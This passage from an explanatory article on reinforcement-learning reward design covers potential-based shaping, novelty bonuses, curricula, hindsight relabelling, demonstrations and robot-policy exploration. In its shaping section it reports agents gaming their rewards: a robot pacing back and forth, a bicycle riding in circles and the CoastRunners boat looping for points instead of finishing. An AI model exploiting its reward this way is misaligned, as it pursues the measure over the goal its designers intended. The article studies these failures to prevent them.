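The undocumented change had already led researchers to compare methods unfairly. An earlier paper reported 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, but the MOORE result came from the V2 rewards and the Soft Modularization result from V1. When McLean and colleagues used V2 for both, Soft Modularization did slightly better.

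They attribute the gap between V1 and V2 mainly to value estimation. The methods in the table are based on soft actor-critic, which, like DDPG, improves its policy using a Q-function. Training reduces the squared error of the Q-function's predictions. If one task's returns are 100 times as large as another's, the same percentage error counts 10,000 times as much, so a shared network may fit the first task well and the second poorly. The V2 rewards have similar scales across tasks, which reduces this problem.

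In McLean and colleagues' tests, the Q-function had a much lower error with V2, and the success rate was higher. The lower error is weak evidence on its own, because smaller rewards produce smaller squared errors even if the predictions are no better in percentage terms.

McLean and colleagues also tested two meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², which train an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML did about equally well with both sets of rewards. McLean and colleagues think this is probably because their versions of these methods use policy gradients with a simple linear baseline instead of a Q-function. The program fits this baseline to each new batch of episodes, so the baseline adjusts at once to large or small rewards. RL² did much worse with V1 than with V2, probably because it also receives past rewards as inputs, which they had not rescaled. Both methods had modest success rates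 even with V2, so a small effect of the rewards would be hard to detect.

The two sets differed in more than scale. The designers derived all the V1 rewards from a single reward for moving an object past a wall, removing steps to adapt it to other tasks. That original reward guided the arm through a fixed sequence of movements and depended on whether the gripper had closed on the object at an earlier step. On some tasks, optimising a V1 reward never produced a high success rate, so some of these rewards may have been misspecified as well as badly scaled.

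For V2, the designers wrote mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks. Each one scores conditions, such as whether the gripper is close to the object, from 0 to 1. When two conditions must both hold, it combines their scores *a* and *b* as

ab / (a + b − ab)

If *a* is 1, the result is *b*, so a condition that the arm already meets has no further effect. The designers aimed for rewards that would let PPO learn each task within 20 million steps, and PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the tasks. The comparison between V1 and V2 therefore mixes the effects of scale and design. The designers found clearer evidence about scale while developing V2, when PPO learned significantly better with a maximum reward of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1.

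## Adding guidance without changing the goal

When a correct reward is too sparse for an agent to find, the obvious remedy is to add smaller rewards for progress, which is called shaping. Suppose a robot gets 10 for walking to a target five steps away, which ends the episode. There is no time limit, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. As in Knox's example, the designer adds 1 for every step towards the target and nothing for a step away. Walking straight there then returns about 14.5. Stepping forward and back forever returns 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50.3, because every forward step earns another 1. The robot's best policy is therefore to keep pacing and never reach the target.

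Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a shaping reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles instead of reaching the goal. Each circle takes the agent towards the goal and then away from it, so the agent gains reward on every lap if the reward counts only the approach.

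OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes similar behaviour in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the reward was the game's own score, with no added shaping. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The remedy below can help with the bicycle, which was distracted from its goal by added guidance, but not with the boat, because it was never rewarded for finishing.

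### Rewarding the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to the form of the added reward. Their solution is to assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and to add this reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up these rewards over an episode of N steps, with the usual discounting:

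[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term γᴺΦ(*s*_N) shrinks to zero if the episode never ends; otherwise, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Only −Φ(*s*₀) remains.

The agent cannot influence where an episode starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking of policies. The same sum applies from any later state, so shaping changes the value of every action in a state *s* by −Φ(*s*), and the best actions there remain the best.

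For the walking robot, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the target. The returns are then:

| Behaviour | Success reward only | Plus 1 for each step closer | Plus the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the target | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back twice, then walk there | 9.2 | 15.9 | 14.2 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

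The change in potential adds exactly 5 to every return, because the robot starts at a potential of −5.

For the cup, the potential might be 0 on the table, 0.3 in the gripper and 0.6 in the gripper above the shelf. An arm that drops the cup loses what it gained by lifting it. With γ at 0.99, the arm also loses 0.003 for each step it spends just holding the cup above the table. The brick-stacking scheme, by contrast, rewarded the arm again on every step that it held the brick.

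Potential-based shaping preserves the goal whether it is right or wrong. If the designer added these potentials to the reward for the cup's height, the arm might learn sooner to hold the cup in the air.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other changes can be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all those that preserve the optimal policies.

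Preserving only the optimal policies is a weaker guarantee, though. The small penalty for leaving an invisible path, described earlier, preserved them but still made an agent that kept searching rank below one that gave up. A potential cannot reorder policies like this.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The guarantee fails if the final potential is not zero. Suppose the arm gets 1 for putting the cup on the shelf, −1 for breaking it and 0 for leaving it on the table. Even with the best policy, the arm breaks the cup in 70% of attempts and shelves it in the other 30%. Trying has an expected return of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the arm should leave the cup on the table.

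The designer now adds a potential of 2 for having the cup at the shelf, and the program keeps that potential when the episode ends, even if the cup is in pieces. With γ at 1, trying returns 1.6, so the shaping has changed the best policy. Forbes and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Grzes with the solution of setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, however it ends. The last step then subtracts the 2, and trying returns −0.4 again.

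If a time limit is part of the task, the potential should be zero when time runs out. But many programs cut episodes short only for convenience and add a value network's prediction of the return that would have followed. The designer should then keep the ordinary potential at the cut-off, because the prediction already accounts for it. Setting it to zero would count the potential twice, giving the walking robot an extra reward of about 5 if it is five steps from the target at the cut-off and about 10 if it is ten steps away.

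Novelty bonuses break the guarantee in a different way, because they depend on what the agent has already seen and not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues start from the fact that any series of bonuses is already a series of differences. If U_t is the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, the bonus at step t is

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

This has the form of potential-based shaping, with −U_t as the potential. The only problem is at the end of the episode, where nothing cancels the total of all the bonuses, and that total depends on what the agent did. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), replaces the last bonus with a charge that cancels the earlier ones:

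F′_{N−1} = −Σ_{n=0}^{N−2} F_n / γ^{N−1−n}

For example, if an agent receives bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the episode ends on the next step, the charge is about 1.02 when γ = 0.99. This is slightly more than the sum of the bonuses because the charge comes later and is discounted more.

Bonuses can help an agent explore even if a penalty at the end always cancels them. Credit assignment is hard over long delays, so the agent is slow to connect the penalty with a step it took much earlier. It follows the bonuses at first and learns only later that they add nothing to its return.

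However, a large deduction at the end of an episode can teach the agent that the states near the end are bad, and the goal is often one of them. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the typical final deduction close to zero. Their more general method, generalised reward matching, can take back each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it.

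They tested these methods in an 8 × 8 grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the hardest setting, the bonus was 0.025 divided by the number of visits to the same position in that episode, and γ was 0.995. Staying one more step on a newly entered square earned a bonus of 0.0125, while reaching the goal one step later reduced the return by at most 0.005, so the plain bonus rewarded delay.

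| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | Did not converge | 635 |
| Plus the plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Plus the bonus, taken back at the end | Did not converge | 635 |
| The same, with the average bonus subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Average subtracted, each bonus taken back ten steps later | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Average subtracted, each bonus taken back one step later | 1.7 million | 38 |

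With the plain bonus, the agent reached the goal but took about 24 more steps than necessary. In an easier setting with γ at 0.99, the plain bonus converged slightly sooner than PBIM, after 1.5 million steps rather than 1.7 million. Each figure seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel processes, so small differences between the methods mean little.

Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method for turning ordinary rewards into potential-based ones. In 2022, another team proved that the method guaranteed only that the first action of each episode would be right for the original task, and that later actions could be wrong.

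The potential itself may also change during training, for instance if a network is still learning it from video. Suppose state A has a potential of 0 and state B a potential of 1, and γ is 1. The agent moves from A to B and earns 1. The network then lowers B's potential to 0, and the agent moves back to A at no cost, so the loop has earned 1. To prevent this, the program must subtract the same value when the agent leaves B as it added when the agent arrived. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change over time without altering the best policies if the program does this:

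F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Many deep reinforcement learning programs make this harder by storing past steps and reusing them for learning much later, which can mix rewards from old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma compared twelve families of adaptive methods and found little theory on how changing rewards interact with stored experience or with neural networks that estimate value.

### When guidance speeds up learning

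Potential-based shaping keeps the goal the same, but doesn't always speed up learning. The ideal potential is V*, the highest return possible from each state. For the walking robot, V* is about 9.70 at four steps from the target, 9.61 at five and 9.51 at six. With these potentials, a step closer from five steps away gives a reward of 0.99 × 9.70 − 9.61, which is 0 apart from rounding, and a step away gives about −0.19. The robot can therefore choose correctly by looking only one step ahead.

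A designer who knew V* exactly would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues show how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. Even a rough estimate can shorten the search if it usually increases along good routes.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains much of what a potential does. After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(*s*,*a*) by a fraction of this error:

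r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(*s*) added to every estimate. The shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The other learner's error contains the same terms, because its estimates are higher by Φ(*s*) and Φ(*s*′). Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount after the same experience. They also choose actions the same way if the choice depends only on the differences between a state's estimates, as in most common methods. In a small environment, the designer can put the guidance into the initial values and leave the reward unchanged, much as Sutton and Barto advise.

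The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial values are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment isn't random, the agent needs only polynomial time.

The walking robot's potential of −5 at the start acts like an initial value estimate of −5, far below the true 9.6. Standing still therefore earns 0.05 per step, and the robot has little reason to try anything else. Adding 20 to every potential except the final one would make standing still earn −0.15 per step and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. But the last step to the target would then earn 10 − 19 = −9, so the robot would try the alternatives many times before it learned that arriving is best. A potential close to the true values avoids both problems.

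Zhou and colleagues found a severe case of this in a grid where an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The basic reward was −1 per step until the goal. They added potential-based shaping, with a negative potential that rose towards zero as the agent collected flags. Because of the discount, the agent got a positive shaping reward whenever it moved without collecting a flag. Q-learning that started from estimates of zero took orders of magnitude longer with shaping than without it. They therefore repeated the comparison with initial estimates of 100,000, which made all untried actions look attractive and restored the incentive to explore.

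Shaping may help a policy-gradient learner even less. If the final potential is zero, the shaped return from step t is G_t − Φ(*s*_t), where G_t is the original return. The potential Φ(*s*_t) doesn't depend on the action the agent takes in *s*_t, so it acts as a baseline. It can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average. On the ten-press lock, even a potential that rose with every correct press would leave the average update as small as before.

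To benefit more, the agent must judge its actions over a shorter horizon. PPO usually does this by combining the rewards from a few steps with a value network's predictions. The benefit fades once the network has learned to predict the effect of the potential.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) studies how much shaping can help learners that explore systematically. The thesis defines the maximum expected hitting cost, which measures how much reward an agent may give up moving from one state to another, and connects this cost to learning speed. Shaping can change the cost by at most a factor of two. That limit applies to a quantity in a theoretical guarantee, so it doesn't rule out much larger gains for agents that explore at random.

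A potential can also lead the agent the wrong way. Suppose the household robot's potential is minus its straight-line distance from the coffee machine in metres. If its dead end is one metre from the machine and the only way out takes it six metres away, it loses about 5 in shaping reward on the way out. The route to the machine remains optimal, so value iteration would still find it, but a robot that looks only a few steps ahead may stay in the dead end.

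### Designing for correctness and speed together

Some methods design the whole reward for speed instead of adding guidance to an existing one. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found that agents learn quickly from rewards that maximise the action gap for a given horizon. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. When it is large, an agent can choose correctly even if its estimates are rough. Finding the reward with the largest gap is an optimisation problem that requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

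Devidze also aims for rewards that people can understand. A potential based on V* can give a different reward for almost every move, which is hard to check by eye. Devidze's first method looks for a reward with few nonzero values that keeps the optimal policies optimal and is as informative as possible. An expert who already knows the optimal policy and its values designs this reward once, before training. In the adaptive version described earlier, the expert redesigns it during training. A third method needs no expert, because the agent learns its own extra rewards and combines them with exploration bonuses.

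Zhou and colleagues' Tiered Reward extends their rule for lava, ordinary cells and a goal to more tiers, and it needs much less knowledge. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best, and the rewards r₁ to r_k must satisfy

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0

With γ at 0.9, suitable rewards for six tiers are −1,111.1, −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0. Staying in one tier forever is then worse than reaching a higher tier and better than falling to a lower one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy is again never plainly inferior, now judged by how well it avoids the worst tier and how early it reaches the better ones. However, a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one may both meet this standard, so the designer cannot use the tiers to choose between them.

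| Method | What makes a reward good | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | It keeps the ranking of all policies, and the potential is close to V* | A correct reward and a rough idea of each state's value |
| Sowerby, Zhou and Littman | It has the largest action gap for a given horizon | A detailed model of the environment |
| Devidze, fixed reward | It keeps the optimal policies, is informative and has few nonzero values | The optimal policy and its values |
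| Devidze, adaptive reward | It is informative for the learner's current policy and easy to interpret | The same, plus the learner's current policy |
| Tiered Reward | Each tier's reward is far enough above the one below | A correct sorting of the states |

On the grid with the flags, Q-learning learned faster from Tiered Reward than from the reward of −1 per step, with or without shaping. Tiered Reward was still the fastest when all the estimates started at 100,000. Zhou and colleagues then trained PPO on three grid worlds with image observations, and it learned fastest overall with Tiered Reward. In one of them, a grid of four rooms, potential-based shaping led at first, and the results varied widely between seeds.

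More tiers usually made learning faster because they gave the agent more information, but in the four rooms performance fell with more than five tiers. PPO needed rewards between −1 and 0, and Zhou and colleagues think scaling them to this range left the higher tiers too close together for the network to distinguish. The scaled rewards still satisfied the inequality but were harder to learn from.

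Mistakes in sorting the states are more serious, because the tiers define the goal. Suppose the designer puts the dead end near the coffee machine in the tier just below the goal. With the rewards above, staying there for ever returns −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Leaving through the next tier down gives a reward of −1.1 on the first step alone, so the robot's best policy is to stay. The same mistake in a potential could slow the robot's learning, but going to the coffee machine would still be its best policy.

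## Changing what the agent experiences instead of the reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it may do little for an agent that never gets near the goal. A designer with a correct sparse reward can keep it and make successes more common. Episodes can start closer to the goal, failed episodes can serve as practice for other goals, and a person can demonstrate the task or correct the agent as it learns. The agent can also start from a policy that has already learned similar tasks. These options have their own requirements, such as a simulator, a person's time or earlier training.

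### Starting closer to the goal

The brick-stacking arm learned from a success-only reward once its episodes began all along successful trajectories, but it needed an existing controller to reach those starting points. Florensa and colleagues removed that requirement in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method needs only one state in which the task is already complete:

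1. Take short random walks from the completed state to find nearby states.
2. Train the agent from these states and estimate its average return from each.
3. Keep the states with a return between a lower and an upper limit.
4. Take random walks from the states that remain, and repeat until the starts cover the normal starting region.

According to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), the designer sets both limits by hand, so that progress is possible but not too easy. With a reward of 1 for success, the average undiscounted return is the success rate p. In the earlier one-parameter example, the gradient was p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and is zero at 0 and 1. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) describes a simpler version that doesn't check returns. States one random step from the goal form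 the first stage, states two steps away form the second, and so on.

Florensa and colleagues' test tasks included putting a ring on a peg and a key in a keyhole. These tasks suit the method because small random movements can take the key out, and the arm can then learn to reverse them. The cup task is harder because a random walk that starts with the cup on the shelf may knock it to the floor, which the arm cannot undo. Step 3 discards such starts, but the remaining ones may never extend back to the table.

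The method also requires a way to put the environment into a chosen state, so with a real robot somebody may have to arrange the objects by hand. On the ten-press lock, an agent that starts with nine correct presses entered needs four attempts on average to find the last one. Working backwards this way, it would need about 40 attempts to find all ten, plus some practice at each stage, instead of a million. However, the designer must already know most of the code to set the lock to nine correct presses.

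### Turning failures into practice for other goals

Hindsight relabelling uses failed episodes. If a robot pushes a box to the wrong place, the episode is still a good example of how to push a box to *that* place. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to a policy that receives the goal as an input. The reward was 0 if the object was close enough to the goal after a step and −1 otherwise.

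Suppose a robot arm must push a box to within 7 cm of a goal at (20, 10), which is 20 cm to the right of the box's starting position and 10 cm further from the robot. The arm pushes the box off course, and after four steps the box is at (12, −5).

| Step | Box after the step (cm) | Distance to goal (20, 10) | Reward | Distance to new goal (12, −5) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 22.4 | −1 | 13.0 | −1 |
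| 2 | (4, −1) | 19.4 | −1 | 8.9 | −1 |
| 3 | (9, −4) | 17.8 | −1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (12, −5) | 17.0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The program stores each step twice. For step 3, the first copy contains the box's old position, the goal (20, 10), the arm's action, a reward of −1 and the box's new position. The second copy changes only the goal, to (12, −5), and the reward, to 0. Both copies are accurate, because the goal affects the arm's action but not how the box responds to it. Relabelling doesn't give the agent a new loophole, because the rule for calculating rewards stays the same.

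The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. DQN and DDPG can do this, but an ordinary policy gradient can't. The designer also needs a way to determine which goal a state satisfies. If the goal is to move a box to a given position, this is just the box's current position, but it is much less obvious for an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen".

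Andrychowicz and colleagues tested DDPG on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks, and a count-based exploration bonus brought only some progress on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. The best version used four or eight new goals per step, drawn from positions the object reached later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in the box's position. This was an early demonstration that a robot could learn such skills from a reward that indicated only success or failure.

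The same study shows how shaping can backfire. It replaced the sparse reward with several based on the object's distance from the goal, including one that rewarded reducing the distance, which is close to potential-based shaping. With each of these rewards, DDPG failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because clumsy pushes usually moved it the wrong way and lowered the reward.

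Relabelling helps little if the agent's failures don't resemble the goal. If a robot arm never lifts the box, every relabelled goal is on the table. To avoid this, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the lifting episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found that mixing in some goals on the table also worked. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without starting any episodes with the box in the gripper, relabelling always failed, and a method that used demonstrations did much better.

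An agent also can't learn from relabelling what the goal is. On the ten-press lock, it would learn to enter any code on request, but not which code opens the lock. If where a puck stops depends partly on luck, relabelling can make a lucky shot look reliable, because the new goal is always wherever the puck stopped.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows the agent a whole successful episode. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks: moving a ball to a target, hammering a nail, opening a door and turning a pen between the fingers. They used 25 demonstrations per task. A person recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality with a sensor glove, except those for the pen task.

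Training began with behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions more likely. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, for example, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The researchers then trained the policy with the natural policy gradient and a success-only reward, while continuing to imitate the demonstrations with a weight of

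w = 0.1 × 0.95^k × (largest advantage in the current batch)

where k is the number of updates so far. The imitation term steers the policy towards the demonstrated actions whether or not they are best, so a permanent one could change the goal. After 50 updates, 0.95^k is about 0.08, which leaves the success reward in control.

The table gives the simulated robot time that each method needed to reach a 90% success rate.

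| Task | Success reward with demonstrations | Shaped reward, no demonstrations | Success reward, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the ball | 5.8 hours | 98 hours | Never |
| Hammer the nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | Never |
| Open the door | 4.7 hours | 16 hours | Never |
| Turn the pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours | 322 hours |

The hand learned between 3.5 and 29 times as fast with demonstrations as with carefully shaped rewards. With shaped rewards, it also moved in odd ways, and its policy for moving the ball worked poorly when the researchers changed the ball's size or weight. The policy trained with demonstrations was more robust, probably because people had demonstrated a robust way to hold the ball.

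These hours exclude the time to record demonstrations and, on a real robot, to reset the scene after each attempt. Collecting demonstrations may still require reward design. People found the pen too hard to turn in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so Rajeswaran and colleagues took the demonstrations for that task from a policy they had trained at length on a shaped reward.

Success may also be limited to familiar starting positions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) trained a policy on the ball task using the original demonstrations and starting positions from a region 30 cm wide. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time in that region, but only 69% across the full 50 cm workspace.

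### Corrections from a person during training

A demonstrator can't foresee every mistake the robot will make. HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots, therefore lets a person take over during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Steer the robot by hand to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes.
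2. Train a classifier on the images. During training, the reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.
3. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. Let the robot practise, and take over briefly with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something unrecoverable.
5. Intervene less often as the robot improves.

The algorithm is off-policy and draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, so their share stays the same however many failures the robot collects. The researchers advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the Q-function's predictions too high. When a person rescues the robot after a bad move, that move appears to lead to success.

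HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task in the study, including inserting computer memory, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt with two arms took six. Policies that imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, was too fast for human corrections, so the robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

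The classifier was usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but it could still classify some failures as successes. The researchers collected extra examples when they found such errors. For tasks with grasping, they also added a small penalty for using the gripper, so the reward wasn't purely sparse.

HIL-SERL did far worse when another team used it as a baseline. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it on five real-robot tasks with the team's own system and with HG-DAgger, which imitates demonstrations and corrections without reinforcement learning. All the methods had the same 20 demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates over 60 test episodes.

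| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two branches of a cable | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, whereas HIL-SERL had needed at least an hour for each of its original tasks. If the baselines stopped at about the same time as ReF-HIL, HIL-SERL may have had too little training. The team also had to adapt the published code to a different robot, and the results don't show how much performance varies between training runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that HIL-SERL can't learn these tasks, though it is good evidence that a new laboratory can't count on reproducing its 100% success rate.

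ReF-HIL's main addition, which concerns credit assignment, is a separate Q-function trained mainly on successful human experience. The main Q-function is penalised for giving human-like actions lower values than the separate one does. On one successful cable-routing episode, the main Q-function's average error after five minutes of training was 0.136 with this addition and 0.648 without it. Without it, the Q-function gave high values to good states near the end of the task but greatly undervalued earlier ones. Removing the addition cut the final success rate on cable routing from 95% to 46.7%.

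On the same task, imitating a person for too long lowered performance. ReF-HIL normally lets the policy choose freely among actions similar to a person's. When Luo, Wang and colleagues added a permanent penalty for departing from a human-like action, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, although they ran each version only once.

### Pretrained robot policies that start at zero

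Vision-language-action policies start with much more experience. They build on a model pretrained on images and text, and learn from many robot demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many use flow matching, in which a network transforms random numbers, in a few steps, into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The training program adds noise to these steps so that the policy explores.

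Pretraining can make a sparse reward easy to learn from, but the benefit may be narrow. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, tested four published versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Each version had received further training on one group of ten tasks. The four versions solved 95, 85, 81 and 74 of 100 episodes on their own groups, but only between 0 and 2 on each of the other groups. The version that solved 74 also attempted 90 further tasks ten times each, and never succeeded on 65 of them.

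*SynthDemo-RL*, a preprint by Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026), measured how far noise alone can help with such tasks. The researchers took π0.5, another pretrained policy, fine-tuned on the original LIBERO tasks, and tested it on 57 altered tasks in which either the objects had moved or the instruction asked for something different. The policy failed all 50 attempts on 27 of them. They then trained it using PPO, a success-only reward and noise in the actions. This raised the success rate above zero on 10 of the 27 tasks and left the other 17 at zero. It also reduced the success rate to zero on three tasks that the policy could sometimes do before.

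A policy that fails all fifty attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to about 6%, so it may already have been able to do some of the ten rescued tasks occasionally. Results also varied by type of change, with PPO rescuing 8 of the 12 tasks with a new instruction but only 2 of the 15 with moved objects.

In Kingetsu and colleagues' own method, a program produces demonstrations. It reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator, plans a grasp and moves the arm through a scripted sequence. After a failure, a language model revises the script using the log and images. The researchers trained the policy on 50 successful episodes per task, then ran PPO with the same reward and as much practice as before.

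| Training | Tasks with any success, of 57 | Average success, moved objects | Average success, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| PPO | 37 | 41.9% | 68.4% |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 57 | 56.2% | 54.1% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, then PPO | 57 | 97.8% | 97.1% |

With new instructions, PPO alone had a higher average than the synthetic demonstrations alone, even though it never succeeded on six of those 28 tasks. Kingetsu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting reward coverage, the share of tasks with at least one success.

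The demonstrations didn't have to be very good. Among the tasks with moved objects, those with a success rate below 50% after training on the demonstrations ended at 97.0% on average, and the others at 98.4%. On the original LIBERO tasks, training on synthetic demonstrations gave a success rate of only 56.7%, compared with 97.7% for human ones, but PPO then raised the 56.7% to 96.0%.

However, the method needs a simulator of the new task, and its scripts can't yet chain several skills together. Learning from the new demonstrations also made the policy forget. Its success rate on one task it had nearly mastered fell from 92% to 20%, though PPO then brought it back to 92%. On a physical robot, a policy trained in simulation failed in preliminary trials when it had to use real camera images. Replaying its simulated movements worked in all 80 attempts, but the objects had to be in the same positions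 as in the simulation.

### A reward for novelty

Yardımcı argues that noise only varies what a policy already does, whereas a new task may need a long sequence of new actions. Venture therefore adds a novelty bonus, using random network distillation on the robot's state and the output of the policy's own vision-language model. This changes the reward, so Yardımcı set the bonus to average a tenth of the reward for one success. But in a test on stored episodes, initialising the bonus differently made it more than twice the reward for success, which could easily have changed which policy was best.

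The first pair of runs, one with the bonus and one without, trained on the 90 further tasks. On the 65 tasks with no initial success, the policy succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without it. The bonus showed no benefit, but the test was very small, with only about 18 attempts per task in each run. A policy that can solve a task once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 2% chance of solving it in 18. Kingetsu and colleagues' PPO runs generated several thousand times as many action chunks per task.

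The bonus may have helped the policy keep its old skills. On the ten tasks it had originally learned, which were not part of this training, the policy went from 74 successes in 100 to 75 with the bonus and 66 without it. The difference between 75 and 66 could be chance (p = 0.12), and Yardımcı trained only one run with the bonus and one without. The full version of the study will use three runs and two larger benchmarks of household tasks.

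### Changing the instruction

Giving an instruction-following policy different instructions can also make it explore. In Jiang, Marangola and colleagues' *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), the policy π0.5 was told to "close the microwave" but instead picked up a nearby mug, much as in a similar task from its training. When told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", it sometimes succeeded with no further training.

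Prompt Driven Exploration (PDE) searches for such instructions automatically:

1. Run the policy with the original instruction and record videos.
2. Give the videos to a vision-language model, which describes what went wrong and proposes five new instructions.
3. Try each instruction ten times, keep those that ever succeed, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.
4. Train the policy using PPO with a mixture of the original and new instructions, and use the original more often as it starts to work.

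The reward always depends on the original task, so an odd or inaccurate instruction can't change the goal. But success with a new instruction is only useful if the policy also learns to succeed with the original one. When an episode used a new instruction *p*, PDE therefore updates the policy for both, by replacing the usual log-probability of each action with

½ log π(a|o, original) + ½ log π(a|o, p)

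where *o* is what the robot observes. The search is cheap, adding 0.4% to the number of simulated steps.

Jiang and colleagues compared PDE with other forms of exploration on 120 altered LIBERO tasks. Hard tasks are those on which the policy initially succeeded less than 10% of the time. All success rates are for the original instructions.

| Exploration method | Hard (47 tasks) | Medium (35) | Easy (38) | All |
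|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.3% | 45.1% | 94.3% | 43.5% |
| Action noise | 13.3% | 78.2% | 96.0% | 58.4% |
| Novelty bonus | 10.5% | 77.5% | 90.9% | 55.5% |
| Learned noise and an entropy bonus | 17.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| PDE | 19.5% | 85.2% | 97.5% | 63.3% |

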